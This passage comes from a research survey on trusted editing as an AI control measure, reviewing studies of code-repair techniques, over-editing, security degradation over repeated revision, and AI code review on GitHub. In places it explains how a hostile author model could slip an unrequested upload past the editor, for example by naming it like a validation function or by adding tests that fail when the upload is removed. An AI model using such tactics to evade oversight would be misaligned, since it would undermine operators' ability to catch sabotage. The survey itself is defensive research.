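The removal rates of 60% to 92% apply to the broken programs in the second column, not to every program a technique changed. Even so, PromSec's deletions alone account for about 58 of the 146 vulnerable programs, or two in five. The remaining failures included code unrelated to the task, output that repeated a single word, and missing imports. In a quarter of SafeCoder's cases, the "secure" program still had a vulnerability that the scanners had missed.

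One task was to create files in a directory that the user names. The original program worked but did not check the name, so an attacker could have made it write elsewhere. The proper repair adds a check and keeps the lines that create the files. CodeGuard+ instead produced the nearly empty function described earlier.

A trusted editor would be right to delete much of what it looks for, including the upload. Deleting a line is a false repair only when the line also does part of the program's intended work, as when the third edit of the sensor function removed the file save. The removal rates above therefore poorly predict how an editor would handle unwanted content that is separate from the rest of the program. They are more relevant when a hostile author has put its addition in a line the program needs, because the editor would then have to rewrite the line or lose its function.

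The last column may matter more for trusted editing, because it shows the break rate on programs in which the scanners found nothing. Across all models and techniques, Dai and colleagues report an average of 42% on BigCodeBench and 35% on SecCodePLT+. On BigCodeBench, the rate ranged from 9% for CodeGuard+ on Mistral to 84% for SafeCoder on the same model. With PromSec, GPT-4o broke 17% of its secure working programs and GPT-3.5 Turbo broke 31%.

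An editor that changed only the suspicious lines should do much better, because it would leave most of a correct program unchanged. These figures are closer to what operators could expect from an editor that discards a flagged program and writes a new one.

### Repeated revision that adds vulnerabilities

Techniques meant to make code safer can also introduce vulnerabilities. On average, they turned 4% of secure programs on BigCodeBench and 7% on SecCodePLT+ into insecure ones. In one task, Qwen2.5-Coder had to copy data from one spreadsheet into another. It first used an ordinary data library. With CodeGuard+, it pasted the file names into a system command, so an attacker could have supplied a file name containing a command of their own.

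Such mistakes can build up over many rounds of revision. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which several static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, without human help, producing 400 versions. The researchers checked every version with static analysers and by hand.

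Shukla and colleagues' best-known result is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This is hard to interpret because the starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, a percentage rise needs a base above zero, and they don't explain which round serves as the base. Their other figures are clearer. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. They also recorded whether the programs kept working but did not report the results, so readers can't tell whether function improved or declined as security fell.

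Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar test with 24 programs in Python and Java. GPT-4o again made ten rounds of changes under four kinds of request, which gave 96 chains of revisions. Semgrep, a static analyser, found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains. Both studies found that the type of request made a large difference:

| Request | Distinct vulnerabilities found, Shukla and colleagues | Chains that ended with more vulnerabilities, Chen and colleagues |
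|---|---|---|
| **Add features** | 158 | 52.8% |
| **Improve performance** | 124 | 38.2% |
| **Improve the code, with no further detail** | 67 | 44.5% |
| **Improve security** | 38 | 28.6% |

The four percentages average 41%, not 43.7%, so they are only approximate, but the ranking is still informative. Asking for better security did the least harm in both studies, but still did some. Shukla and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to add layers of encryption or validation that did not fit together, replace standard library calls with its own versions, and use outdated methods. Security improved in 27% of the rounds with security requests, mostly among the first three, and vulnerabilities introduced later often cancelled the gains.

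A trusted editor's instructions would most resemble the security request, and it would probably work for one round rather than ten, so the danger of accumulation would be small. That danger would grow if operators told the editor to keep revising until nothing looked suspicious.

Later experiments by Chen and colleagues found lower rates for other models, but they counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, so the results are not comparable with the 43.7%. Such vulnerabilities increased in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. But for Claude and DeepSeek, the average number per program fell slightly with revision.

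Scanners can also miss damage that revision tends to cause. In one chain, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated input. The remaining code matched no vulnerability rule, so Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new. In another chain, a user asked for an administrator's shortcut and the model added a way around the permission checks. A trusted editor could also remove an unfamiliar safety check if it mistook the check for clutter.

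### Repairing infrastructure code

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026), the largest of these studies, had milder results. It examined infrastructure code, which describes cloud resources such as servers, storage and access permissions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations for 458 requests under several prompts and settings. After each version, a validator checked the syntax and the scanner Checkov checked it against 30 security rules. The models then received the errors and had up to five rounds to repair them, which produced 5,968 usable histories.

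At least one rule went from pass to fail in 13.8% of the histories. This includes cases where a rule fails for only part of a configuration, such as when one of two storage buckets loses its encryption. Counting only rules that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere lowers the share to 3.3%.

Agyekum and Santos call 3.3% the conservative, defensible rate and describe most of the other cases as measurement artifacts. But when a bucket loses its encryption, that is a real loss even if a neighbouring bucket is still protected. The true rate probably lies between 3.3% and the rate that includes those other cases.

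The average share of security rules passed rose from 73.2% in the first version to 83.4% after four rounds, then slipped to 82.6% after the fifth. The set of configurations averaged changed between rounds, because some dropped out once they had passed every check and others could be checked only after a syntax repair. The models later reversed 37% of the losses, usually in the next round. Losses were more common when a repair rewrote more of the file.

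The main difference from the GPT-4o studies is probably the feedback. The models in those studies received a broad request to improve working code, whereas the models here received a list of specific failures and could stop once everything passed. But the study provides little evidence about whether the infrastructure still did what the user wanted. The validator checked only that the file was well formed, so a model could have satisfied a failing rule by deleting the resource it applied to.

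### Methods that protect both aims

Security and function do not have to conflict. *CodeSecEval*, a benchmark of 255 Python tasks covering 77 types of weakness, pairs each insecure program with a secure one that does the same job. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes how human annotators revised each pair until the secure program passed all its tests and the insecure one failed at least one security test. Every task therefore has a repair that removes the weakness and keeps the function. The tests also measure security better than a scanner does, because they run the program and exploit the flaw. *SECODEPLT*, a newer edition of the set that Dai and colleagues extended, applies the same idea to more than 5,900 samples in Python, Java and C/C++ and includes working demonstrations of the attacks.

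Of the four techniques Dai and colleagues tested, only CodeGuard+ clearly raised the combined score, and it did so with CodeLlama and Mistral on BigCodeBench tasks. It had an advantage because the researchers first scanned the untreated model's code and gave CodeGuard+ constraints matching the weaknesses they found. An operator could similarly give a trusted editor a precise account of what is wrong with the code.

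The gains should be read with some caution. On Mistral, two scanners rated CodeGuard+'s code less secure than before, so the combined score rose because more programs worked. For CodeLlama and Mistral only, the researchers also automatically corrected indentation errors in CodeGuard+'s output before testing it. Dai and colleagues did not test INDICT, a 2024 method in which critics discuss both the security and the helpfulness of code. Its design directly addresses the conflict between the two, since a critic concerned with helpfulness would have reason to object to an empty function.

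The strongest evidence for a method that protects both aims comes from the second half of Chen and colleagues' work. Using GPT-5-Nano as the author model, they compared several *gates*, which are automatic checks that reject a failing revision and restore the previous version. Claude Opus 4.5, which took no part in the revisions, then looked for hidden security losses such as missing validation.

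| Check on each revision | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with more hidden security problems |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| **Security instructions in the prompt** | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| **Self-Refine** | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| **Scanner** | 0% | 20.8% |
| **Tests** | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| **Scanner and tests** | 0% | 12.5% |
| **SCAFFOLD-CEGIS** | 0% | 2.1% |

A scanner gate necessarily prevents new scanner findings, so the 0% is expected. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gate made hidden problems worse because a model that passes the scan may attempt larger changes. However, with 96 chains per method, the difference between 20.8% and 12.5% is 20 chains against 12, which could be due to chance. The table does show that neither tests nor a scanner reduced the hidden problems.

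SCAFFOLD-CEGIS adds two checks. Before each revision, it identifies and locks code that protects the program, such as input validation, permission checks and safe database queries. It also limits how many lines a revision may add or delete. A revision must pass the tests, add no serious scanner findings, stay within the size limit and leave the locked code in place. If it fails, the model receives the reason and tries again.

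These reports raised the share of rejected revisions that the model repaired from 23% to 53%, and the share of requested changes it completed from 66% to 77%. Existing function survived because every accepted revision had to pass the tests, but almost a quarter of the requested changes were still not completed.

The results come from small, single-file programs. The measure of hidden problems favours the method, because it counts missing protective code, which the locks prevent. It also depends on one model's judgement. Still, the fall from 12 chains to 2 is unlikely to be chance, and the method plausibly caused it, since the gate checks each new version for specific things it must keep.

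An operator could put a similar gate after a trusted editor and reject any edit that makes the program fail a test it previously passed. This would catch many edits that delete code instead of repairing it. But the operator should not rely on tests written by the untrusted author, because that author could include a test that fails when the upload is removed.

Locks carry a similar risk because SCAFFOLD-CEGIS finds protective functions partly by their names, such as those that begin with "validate". A hostile author could give its upload function such a name, and the gate would stop the editor from deleting it. None of these experiments included an author trying to exploit the safeguards.

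## Measurements of what editors change beyond the fault

A limit on the size of a revision, like the one in SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, helps only if models tend to change more than a repair needs. Tests can't show whether they do, because a one-line fix and a complete rewrite can pass the same tests. To measure over-editing, researchers have to know in advance the smallest repair that would have worked.

### Excess edit distance

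Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, damaged working programs themselves so that undoing the damage would be a known minimal repair. They took 400 Python problems with reference solutions from BigCodeBench and inserted one or two small faults into each solution, such as a reversed comparison or a slice that stops one element early. They kept only damaged programs that failed their tests. Half of the minimal repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

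Their main measure treats a program as a sequence of tokens, which here are names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks. The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a distance d between 0 and 1. With C for the damaged program, G for the minimal repair and M for the model's repair,

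excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

A shortened version of the sensor function shows how this works:

```python
# damaged program, 20 tokens
recent = readings[-n:-1]
return sum(recent) / len(recent)

# a model's repair, 24 tokens
if not readings:
    return 0
recent = readings[-n:]
return sum(recent) / len(recent)
```

The minimal repair deletes two tokens, the second minus sign and the 1, so its distance is 2/20 = 0.10. The model's repair deletes the same two tokens and adds six, so its distance is 8/24 = 0.33. The excess is 0.23, although both repairs return the right average whenever there are readings.

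Zhu and colleagues calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests, and checked the measure against human judgement. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. When most of them preferred one repair, they chose the one with the lower excess in 95% of cases for ease of review and 97% for faithfulness to the original. A high excess does not always mean over-editing. An annotator examined 100 high-excess repairs and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

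### Sixty added lines for a one-line bug

In one of the programs, a boundary was off by one, and changing a single line fixes it. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to validate the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both pass all five tests, none of which required the additions.

Zhu and colleagues gave the same program to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the size of the edit depended heavily on the model. Results over all 400 programs also varied widely. The table gives results without extended reasoning, first for a plain request to fix the function and then for a request that also asked the model to preserve the original code:

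| Model | Pass@1, plain | Pass@1, preserve | Excess, plain | Excess, preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 91.8% | 93.2% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 86.0% | 88.0% | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 80.8% | 83.5% | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 77.5% | 77.0% | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 77.0% | 78.2% | 0.327 | 0.285 |

The models that changed least also passed most often here. This fits the design of the test, in which each program was correct except for one or two small faults, so the existing code was a better guide to the behavior being tested than anything the model added. The result doesn't prove that large edits cause failures.

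Repairs of faulty slice bounds had the highest average excess of any fault type (0.353), yet 87% of them passed. Such faults were rare in the main set, so the exact figure may not be reliable, but the sensor function contains one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models treat a one-token bug as a sign that the surrounding code is also unsafe.

### The preservation instruction

The preservation instruction was a clause at the end of the request, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 settings, each a model with or without extended reasoning, it lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised Pass@1 by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in every setting, and Pass@1 rose in 40. With the instruction, repairs also added 27% less cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches and nesting.

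The plain request asked the model to "fix and complete" a function that was already complete, which may have led it to make additions. Part of the gain could therefore come from correcting a misleading prompt. But the effect held for other wordings of the preservation instruction. With Qwen3-14B, asking for the smallest possible patch cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines cut it to 0.024. Pass@1 stayed between 79% and 81% throughout, so even the strictest limit barely affected correctness on these small faults.

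Five open-weight models also improved, and their average Pass@1 rose from 78.8% to 82.8%. This matters for trusted editing because the editor would be a weaker model. An operator who wanted the editor to repair ordinary errors would have good reason to include such an instruction.

A model told to keep as much as possible might also keep a questionable upload. The instruction's effect on unwanted content is unknown because none of the 400 programs contained any.

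### Reasoning, size and training

Extended reasoning did not reliably make edits smaller. With the plain request, it slightly reduced excess changes for most of the models compared, but not for Claude Opus 4.7. With the preservation instruction, it kept edits by Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closer to the original, but moved edits by DeepSeek V3.2 further from it.

Larger models repaired more programs, but their edits were not consistently smaller. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

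Training had a clearer effect, but the method mattered. Zhu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on damaged programs and tested it on 20 kinds of fault that it had not seen in training. They compared imitation of minimal repairs with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own repairs and receives a score for each:

| Training | Pass@1, familiar faults | Pass@1, new faults | Excess, new faults | Change on a general coding benchmark |
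|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The imitating model had mostly learned to undo the particular faults in its training data. Its near-zero excess on new faults was measured only on the minority of programs it repaired. A trusted editor trained to delete known examples of unwanted content could fail in the same way on a new kind.

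In reinforcement learning, a working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. With a reward for correctness alone, the excess on new faults was 0.189 instead of 0.050, and Pass@1 was slightly lower. On real bugs in Java programs, the trained model's excess was also lower, at about half that of the original model, but both models repaired only about 7% of the bugs.

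### Lines that the repair needed

Excess distance measures the size of an edit but doesn't show which changes were useful. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) scores edits line by line. *Precision* is the share of edited lines that the repair needed, with a small allowance for slightly longer fixes, and *recall* is the share of bugs repaired. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes one while changing five lines, recall is 50% and precision is 20%.

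Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex each passed the tests about 76% of the time on the main set, but precision was 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Both had instructions to change as little as possible. Letting models revise up to three more times raised pass rates and recall but generally not precision. Showing them the tests and error messages did not solve the precision problem either.

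On a smaller set with multi-line bugs, GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the time with 61% precision, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76% of the time with 78% precision. A model can therefore rewrite more than it needs to and still pass more often than one that makes more precise edits.

Unneeded changes can also introduce new bugs. The researchers inspected a sample of repairs that contained some correct edits but still failed the tests. In 39% of these, the model had fixed every original bug but introduced a new one. Another 31% contained no unnecessary edits but left a bug in place.

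### When added checks are worth having

Some extra code may be useful even if no test requires it. Input validation, for example, can prevent a failure that the tests never trigger. A measure that counts every added line against the editor could therefore penalise good work.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 530 high-excess repairs into categories, allowing more than one per repair. The most common extra was added validation, checks or fallbacks, which it found in 64% of the repairs. It also labeled 63% as solving the task afresh instead of patching the existing code, and 35% as changing the program's outputs or side effects. Labels from other models largely matched these, though less so for changed outputs.

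Added checks can also change behaviour. In the sensor example, the model's repair returns 0 when there are no readings, where the original would have stopped with an error. That error would have revealed a failed sensor, while an average of 0 might be mistaken for real data. In a real case from the study, GPT-5.5 repaired a program that recorded processor use as one record per line. The repaired version collected the records and wrote them as a single list. The tests passed, but any other program that read the file line by line could have stopped working.

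Extra edits sometimes fix real bugs. Chai and colleagues found that 1.9% of the low-precision repairs they inspected corrected a bug the reference solution had missed, while 9.8% added redundant checks and 67% modified correct code. In security work, a missing check may itself be the fault, as in the program that created files without validating their names, and a minimal repair would then include the check.

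The objection is a good reason not to treat excess distance as a measure of quality, but a weaker reason to let a trusted editor add checks freely. The editor could instead list the checks as suggestions, which would keep the edit small enough to review and let someone who knows the program decide whether to add them.

### Damage over long chains of edits

These experiments mostly concern a single repair of a short program. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to real documents. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python.

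Each edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. A model might split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then, in a new session, merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would restore the original ledger, so the researchers can measure damage without knowing what the intermediate files should contain. For each field, they wrote a program that compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. The score drops if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg.

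The main test had ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents of a few thousand tokens. The model also received other files on the same topic that it didn't need for the edits. In the table, a severe loss is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe loss after 2 edits | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
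| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

These three were the strongest models tested, and they lost an average of about 25% of the documents' content, measured by the scores. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Many round trips left the document almost intact, and most of the damage came from a few severe losses, so an operator who checked a handful of edits could easily miss the harmful one.

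Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 edits. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence about trusted editing of Python programs. It is more relevant to an editor that works on reports, spreadsheets or configuration files.

For a trusted editor that makes one pass, the most relevant scores are those after two edits, the shortest series the method can measure. These scores are a poor guide to longer chains, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%) but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. In a chain, each edit after the first starts from a document that earlier edits may have damaged, and sometimes the content that an instruction refers to has disappeared. Chains can also mix different tasks. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after 20 edits when it repeated one task and its reverse, but 67% when the tasks varied, although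 the two scores were nearly equal after the first round trip. Document length also mattered more in longer chains, as each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20.

Trusted editing would also become a chain of revisions if an agent worked on the same files for days and an editor rewrote parts of them after every task.

Many of the benchmark's tasks reorganise the whole document, which models found harder than local changes, so a trusted editor that removes one suspicious passage should do less damage. Tools for making targeted changes could help in principle, but four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average with basic tools, and mostly rewrote whole files instead of editing them with code. The scores can also miss incomplete work, because a model that carries out only part of an instruction has less to reverse. Microsoft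 Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the work as a controlled test of how well information survives, which is narrower than a test of how well models do a job.

The kind of damage differed with the strength of the model. For two of the weakest models, missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss. For the two Claude models it accounted for 22% to 27%, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong. If weak trusted editors behave like these weak models, counting entries or sections before and after the edit would catch much of the damage, though it would miss errors such as a changed number.

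### Small edits and full rewrites

Editing aims to remove faults and keep the author model's useful work, but these aims conflict over how much to change. Suppose the faults are two uploads that the author model put in a program, and the editor notices only one. A small edit deletes that upload and keeps the useful work, but it also leaves the other upload. If the editor writes a new program from the user's request, both uploads disappear, but so does the author's work, and the result is only as good as the editor can make it.

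| | Small edit | Full rewrite from the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Unwanted content the editor notices** | Removed | Removed |
| **Unwanted content the editor misses** | Stays | Disappears |
| **Ordinary errors the editor misses** | Stay | Disappear, but the editor may make its own |
| **Working code beyond the editor's ability** | Stays | Lost |
| **What a reviewer has to read** | A few lines | The whole program |

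This comparison rests on reasoning about how edits work, not on measurements. It also assumes that the editor writes without copying the original. An editor that rewrites a program while looking at it may reproduce the second upload in a different form, leaving the operator with the drawbacks of a rewrite but not its main benefit. Rewriting only half the program is also unsafe. If the editor doesn't know where the second upload is, the upload has roughly an even chance of surviving, and the rewrite still puts half of the working code at risk.

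The measurements are mainly evidence about the harm rewriting can do. The preservation instruction raised Pass@1, which supports making small edits when a program is nearly right. Some repairs fixed every original bug but added a new one, which shows that extra changes can undo a good edit. GPT-5.5 had a high pass rate despite its low precision, which suggests that extra changes need not do harm, but GPT-5.5 is a strong model. A rewrite raises accuracy only if the editor succeeds more often than the author on the same tasks, and a weaker editor rarely would.

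None of these experiments measured the benefit of rewriting, because none planted unwanted content and counted how much survived. Zhu and colleagues' programs would suit such a test. Researchers could add an unrequested upload to each program, ask a weaker model to repair the result with and without the preservation instruction, and count the uploads that remain and the programs that still work.

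Until someone runs that test, the choice between a small edit and a full rewrite depends on what an operator fears most. If a program is routine and unlikely to contain unwanted content, a small edit keeps more of the stronger model's work. A full rewrite is easier to justify if a single missed upload would be a disaster and the weaker model can do the task adequately, though in that case the stronger model may not have been needed.

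## Records of AI code review in real projects

A developer proposes a change to a shared program in a *pull request*. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the developers decide what to do about the comments before they merge the change. Several companies now offer AI reviewers that post such comments automatically. GitHub, which hosts the code of many software projects, has a public record of the comments and of what developers did next.

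These records cover critiques, and a person usually decides whether to change the code in response. They include no trusted editor that rewrites a program without a person's approval, so applying them to trusted editing is again an inference. They do show how often developers find a model's critiques worth acting on and how many poor ones they read.

### Applied, closed and repaired

Three different events can follow a comment. A developer may apply the edit that the reviewer suggested, someone may close the comment thread, and the fault may disappear from the program. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that studies and companies often count one of the first two as if it were the third. The wrong slice in the sensor function shows how they come apart:

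| What the developer does | Suggestion applied | Thread closed | Fault repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commits the reviewer's `readings[-n:]` and closes the thread** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Writes a different fix and forgets the thread** | No | No | Yes |
| **Decides that the comment is mistaken and closes the thread** | No | Yes | No |
| **Commits a suggested `readings[-3:]`, which is right only for n = 3** | Yes | Yes | No |

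A later edit can also bring a repaired fault back while the thread stays closed.

Alenezi built 441 short revision histories of small Python programs with known faults and tested several rules for deciding when a fault was fixed. One rule, which treated a comment as settled once the commented lines had changed, was wrong in 460 of the 631 cases (73%) where the fault remained. Running the reviewer's own example as a test reduced this error rate to 37%, and running three tests reduced it to 11%. These rates depend on how many cosmetic edits and partial fixes Alenezi wrote into the histories, so they don't estimate how often faults remain after GitHub threads are closed.

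Since August 2026, developers who close a comment by Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, can mark it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", according to GitHub (2026). These labels were not available to the studies so far. They will help later studies, although "Addressed" records a developer's opinion rather than a test result.

### Comments that developers closed

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted closed threads. They collected 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex had left in 341 Python projects:

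| Reviewer | Comments | Threads closed | Most common subjects of the closed comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copilot** | 45,668 | 72.9% | Other ways to write the code (22%), documentation (20%), functional defects (18%) |
| **Cursor** | 6,778 | 67.2% | Functional defects (88%) |
| **Codex** | 2,267 | 54.8% | Functional defects (89%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the closed comments, so the 88% means that most of Cursor's closed comments were about defects, not that developers closed 88% of its comments about defects. Other counts in the paper, which leave out threads that only an AI agent closed, imply that developers accepted about 67% of comments on how the program works and 74% of comments on its style, structure or documentation. Comments on how the program works usually ask for more work and can be wrong in more ways.

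Developers also accepted comments more often when they included replacement code (75.5%, against 64.6% without it). The difference may reflect how simple the fix was rather than the code itself, since reviewers can most easily offer code for simple fixes. Together, all the features that Cynthia and colleagues measured predicted acceptance only slightly better than guessing (0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5).

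The 18-point gap between Copilot and Codex does not show which is more accurate, because the products worked in different projects, commented on different kinds of problem and ran under settings that outsiders cannot see. Until August 2026, Copilot did not review pull requests above 300 files or 20,000 lines, which kept some of the hardest cases out of its record. All the projects were large and active, and their developers had chosen to use an AI reviewer, so teams that tried one and gave up are probably underrepresented.

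### Suggestions that reached the code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. It compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. When a comment included replacement code, developers added that code to the program 56.5% of the time if the reviewer was a person and 16.6% of the time if it was an AI.

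The AI reviewers made far more suggestions than the human reviewers (88,011 against 25,673), but developers adopted almost the same number from each group, about 14,500. The clearest measure of noise in these records is the number of suggestions left unused for each one adopted, which was five for AI reviewers and less than one for human reviewers.

To count as adopted, a suggestion had to pass several checks. A later commit had to change the same line, nobody could undo the change afterwards, and the project had to merge the pull request. The new code also had to resemble the suggestion more than it resembled the original, by this measure:

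```
similarity(a, b) = terms that a and b share / number of terms in the longer one
```

Suppose an AI reviewer suggests replacing `recent = readings[-n:-1]` with `recent = readings[-n:]`. The developer agrees that the slice is wrong but writes `recent = last_values(readings, n)`. If names and numbers count as terms, the new line shares three of its four terms with both the suggestion and the original. The similarities are equal, so the suggestion counts as unadopted even though the comment led to a repair. The 16.6% figure therefore measures how often suggestions were applied and understates how often comments led to repairs.

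Even among suggestions about defects alone, developers adopted 53.7% of those from people and 16.7% of those from AI reviewers, so the subject of the suggestions does not explain the gap. Other differences might. People offered replacement code in only a fifth of their conversations, perhaps only when they were sure of it, while AI reviewers did so in more than half. A human reviewer may also know the project's conventions and may have the authority to hold up a merge until the developer complies. Suggestions in rejected pull requests count as unadopted, however good they were, so the rates also depend on which pull requests each kind of reviewer saw.

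### Reasons for refusal

In the data of Cynthia and colleagues, 15,652 comments stayed open, and 93% of those never received a reply. The team read 470 of the open threads in which the pull request's author had answered. In 114 of them, the author had accepted the comment and merely left the thread open. The most common replies in the other 356 were:

| Reply | Threads |
|---|---|
| **The code is meant to be that way** | 112 |
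| **The comment is wrong** | 67 |
| **The developer disagrees or asks for evidence** | 39 |
| **The point needs more discussion** | 36 |
| **Someone else, often an AI agent, should deal with it** | 31 |
| **The change can wait** | 25 |

In one thread, the reviewer flagged an alert that was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. The reviewer could not have known this from the code alone. The paper takes its title from one of the 11 replies that dismissed a comment as worthless.

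Zhong and colleagues classified 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a response. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem differently. In another 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed it, but the researchers found no matching commit. In these last two groups, which make up more than a third of the suggestions, the developers seem to have agreed that there was a problem.

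Neither sample represents all refusals. Developers who answer a comment may object more strongly than those who ignore it, or may be more careful in general, so these samples don't show that 29% of all unused AI suggestions were wrong.

### More code after AI suggestions

For 8,985 adopted suggestions, Zhong and colleagues measured the source file before and after the change. They applied each suggestion separately, so that other edits to the file would not affect the result. Of 111 measures of size and structure, nine differed significantly between human and AI suggestions, including these:

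| Average change per adopted suggestion | Human reviewer | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| **Executable statements** | +0.033 | +0.093 |
| **Cyclomatic complexity, summed over the file** | −0.063 | +0.044 |

Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a program, so each added condition raises it. The differences between AI and human suggestions are small. It took four adopted AI suggestions to add about one line of code, compared with more than eleven human suggestions.

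This resembles the over-editing in repair experiments, but here nobody knows the smallest change that would have worked. The subjects of the suggestions may explain part of the difference. Defects accounted for 38% of the AI suggestions and only 2% of the human ones, and repairing a defect often means adding a check. Zhong and colleagues did not compare the growth separately for each subject. They also found differences between products, with suggestions from one, Greptile, reducing complexity on average.

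### Pull requests that only AI reviewed

The records closest to trusted editing are those in which a model wrote the code. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests written by coding agents, each with at least one review comment. AI reviewers acting alone had only commented and never formally approved a change or demanded one. The comparison therefore covers the 2,456 pull requests on which nobody had taken a formal decision of that kind:

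| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI only** | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| **Mostly AI** | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| **AI and people equally** | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| **Mostly people** | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| **People only** | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Leaving out the pull requests that were still open, projects merged 56% of those with AI-only review and 76% of those with human-only review.

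Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers cannot effectively replace people, but the merge rates only weakly support this. An AI reviewer can comment on every pull request, while a maintainer (someone who runs the project) spends time on changes that look worth having. A pull request that interests no maintainer may therefore receive only AI comments before the project closes it for unrelated reasons. The AI-only group also included security scanners, whose comments may indicate a problem in the code. GitHub's own scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests in that group.

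A merge rate is also a poor measure of a reviewer's quality, because it would fall if an AI reviewer correctly pointed out an unrequested upload and the project rejected the change.

To find out whether noise had caused the rejections, Chowdhury and colleagues searched the comments on those 98 pull requests for words about serious problems, such as crashes, security flaws or poor performance. In 59 of them, at most 30% of the comments contained such words. But they did not do the same for merged pull requests, so the comments on rejected ones may have been no noisier than usual. The method could also count a correct remark as noise if it contained none of these words, such as a comment that a slice leaves out the newest reading.

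Small differences in definition can reverse such results. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that independent review could be more common or less common for agent-written pull requests than for human-written ones, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counted as an independent reviewer. Review habits are also changing quickly. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, so a merge rate from 2025 may describe a practice that many projects have since dropped.

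### OpenAI's reviewer of its own model's code

Developers of AI reviewers have better data on them than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in the results. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models and runs on every pull request inside the company. By October 2025 the reviewer was also checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day.

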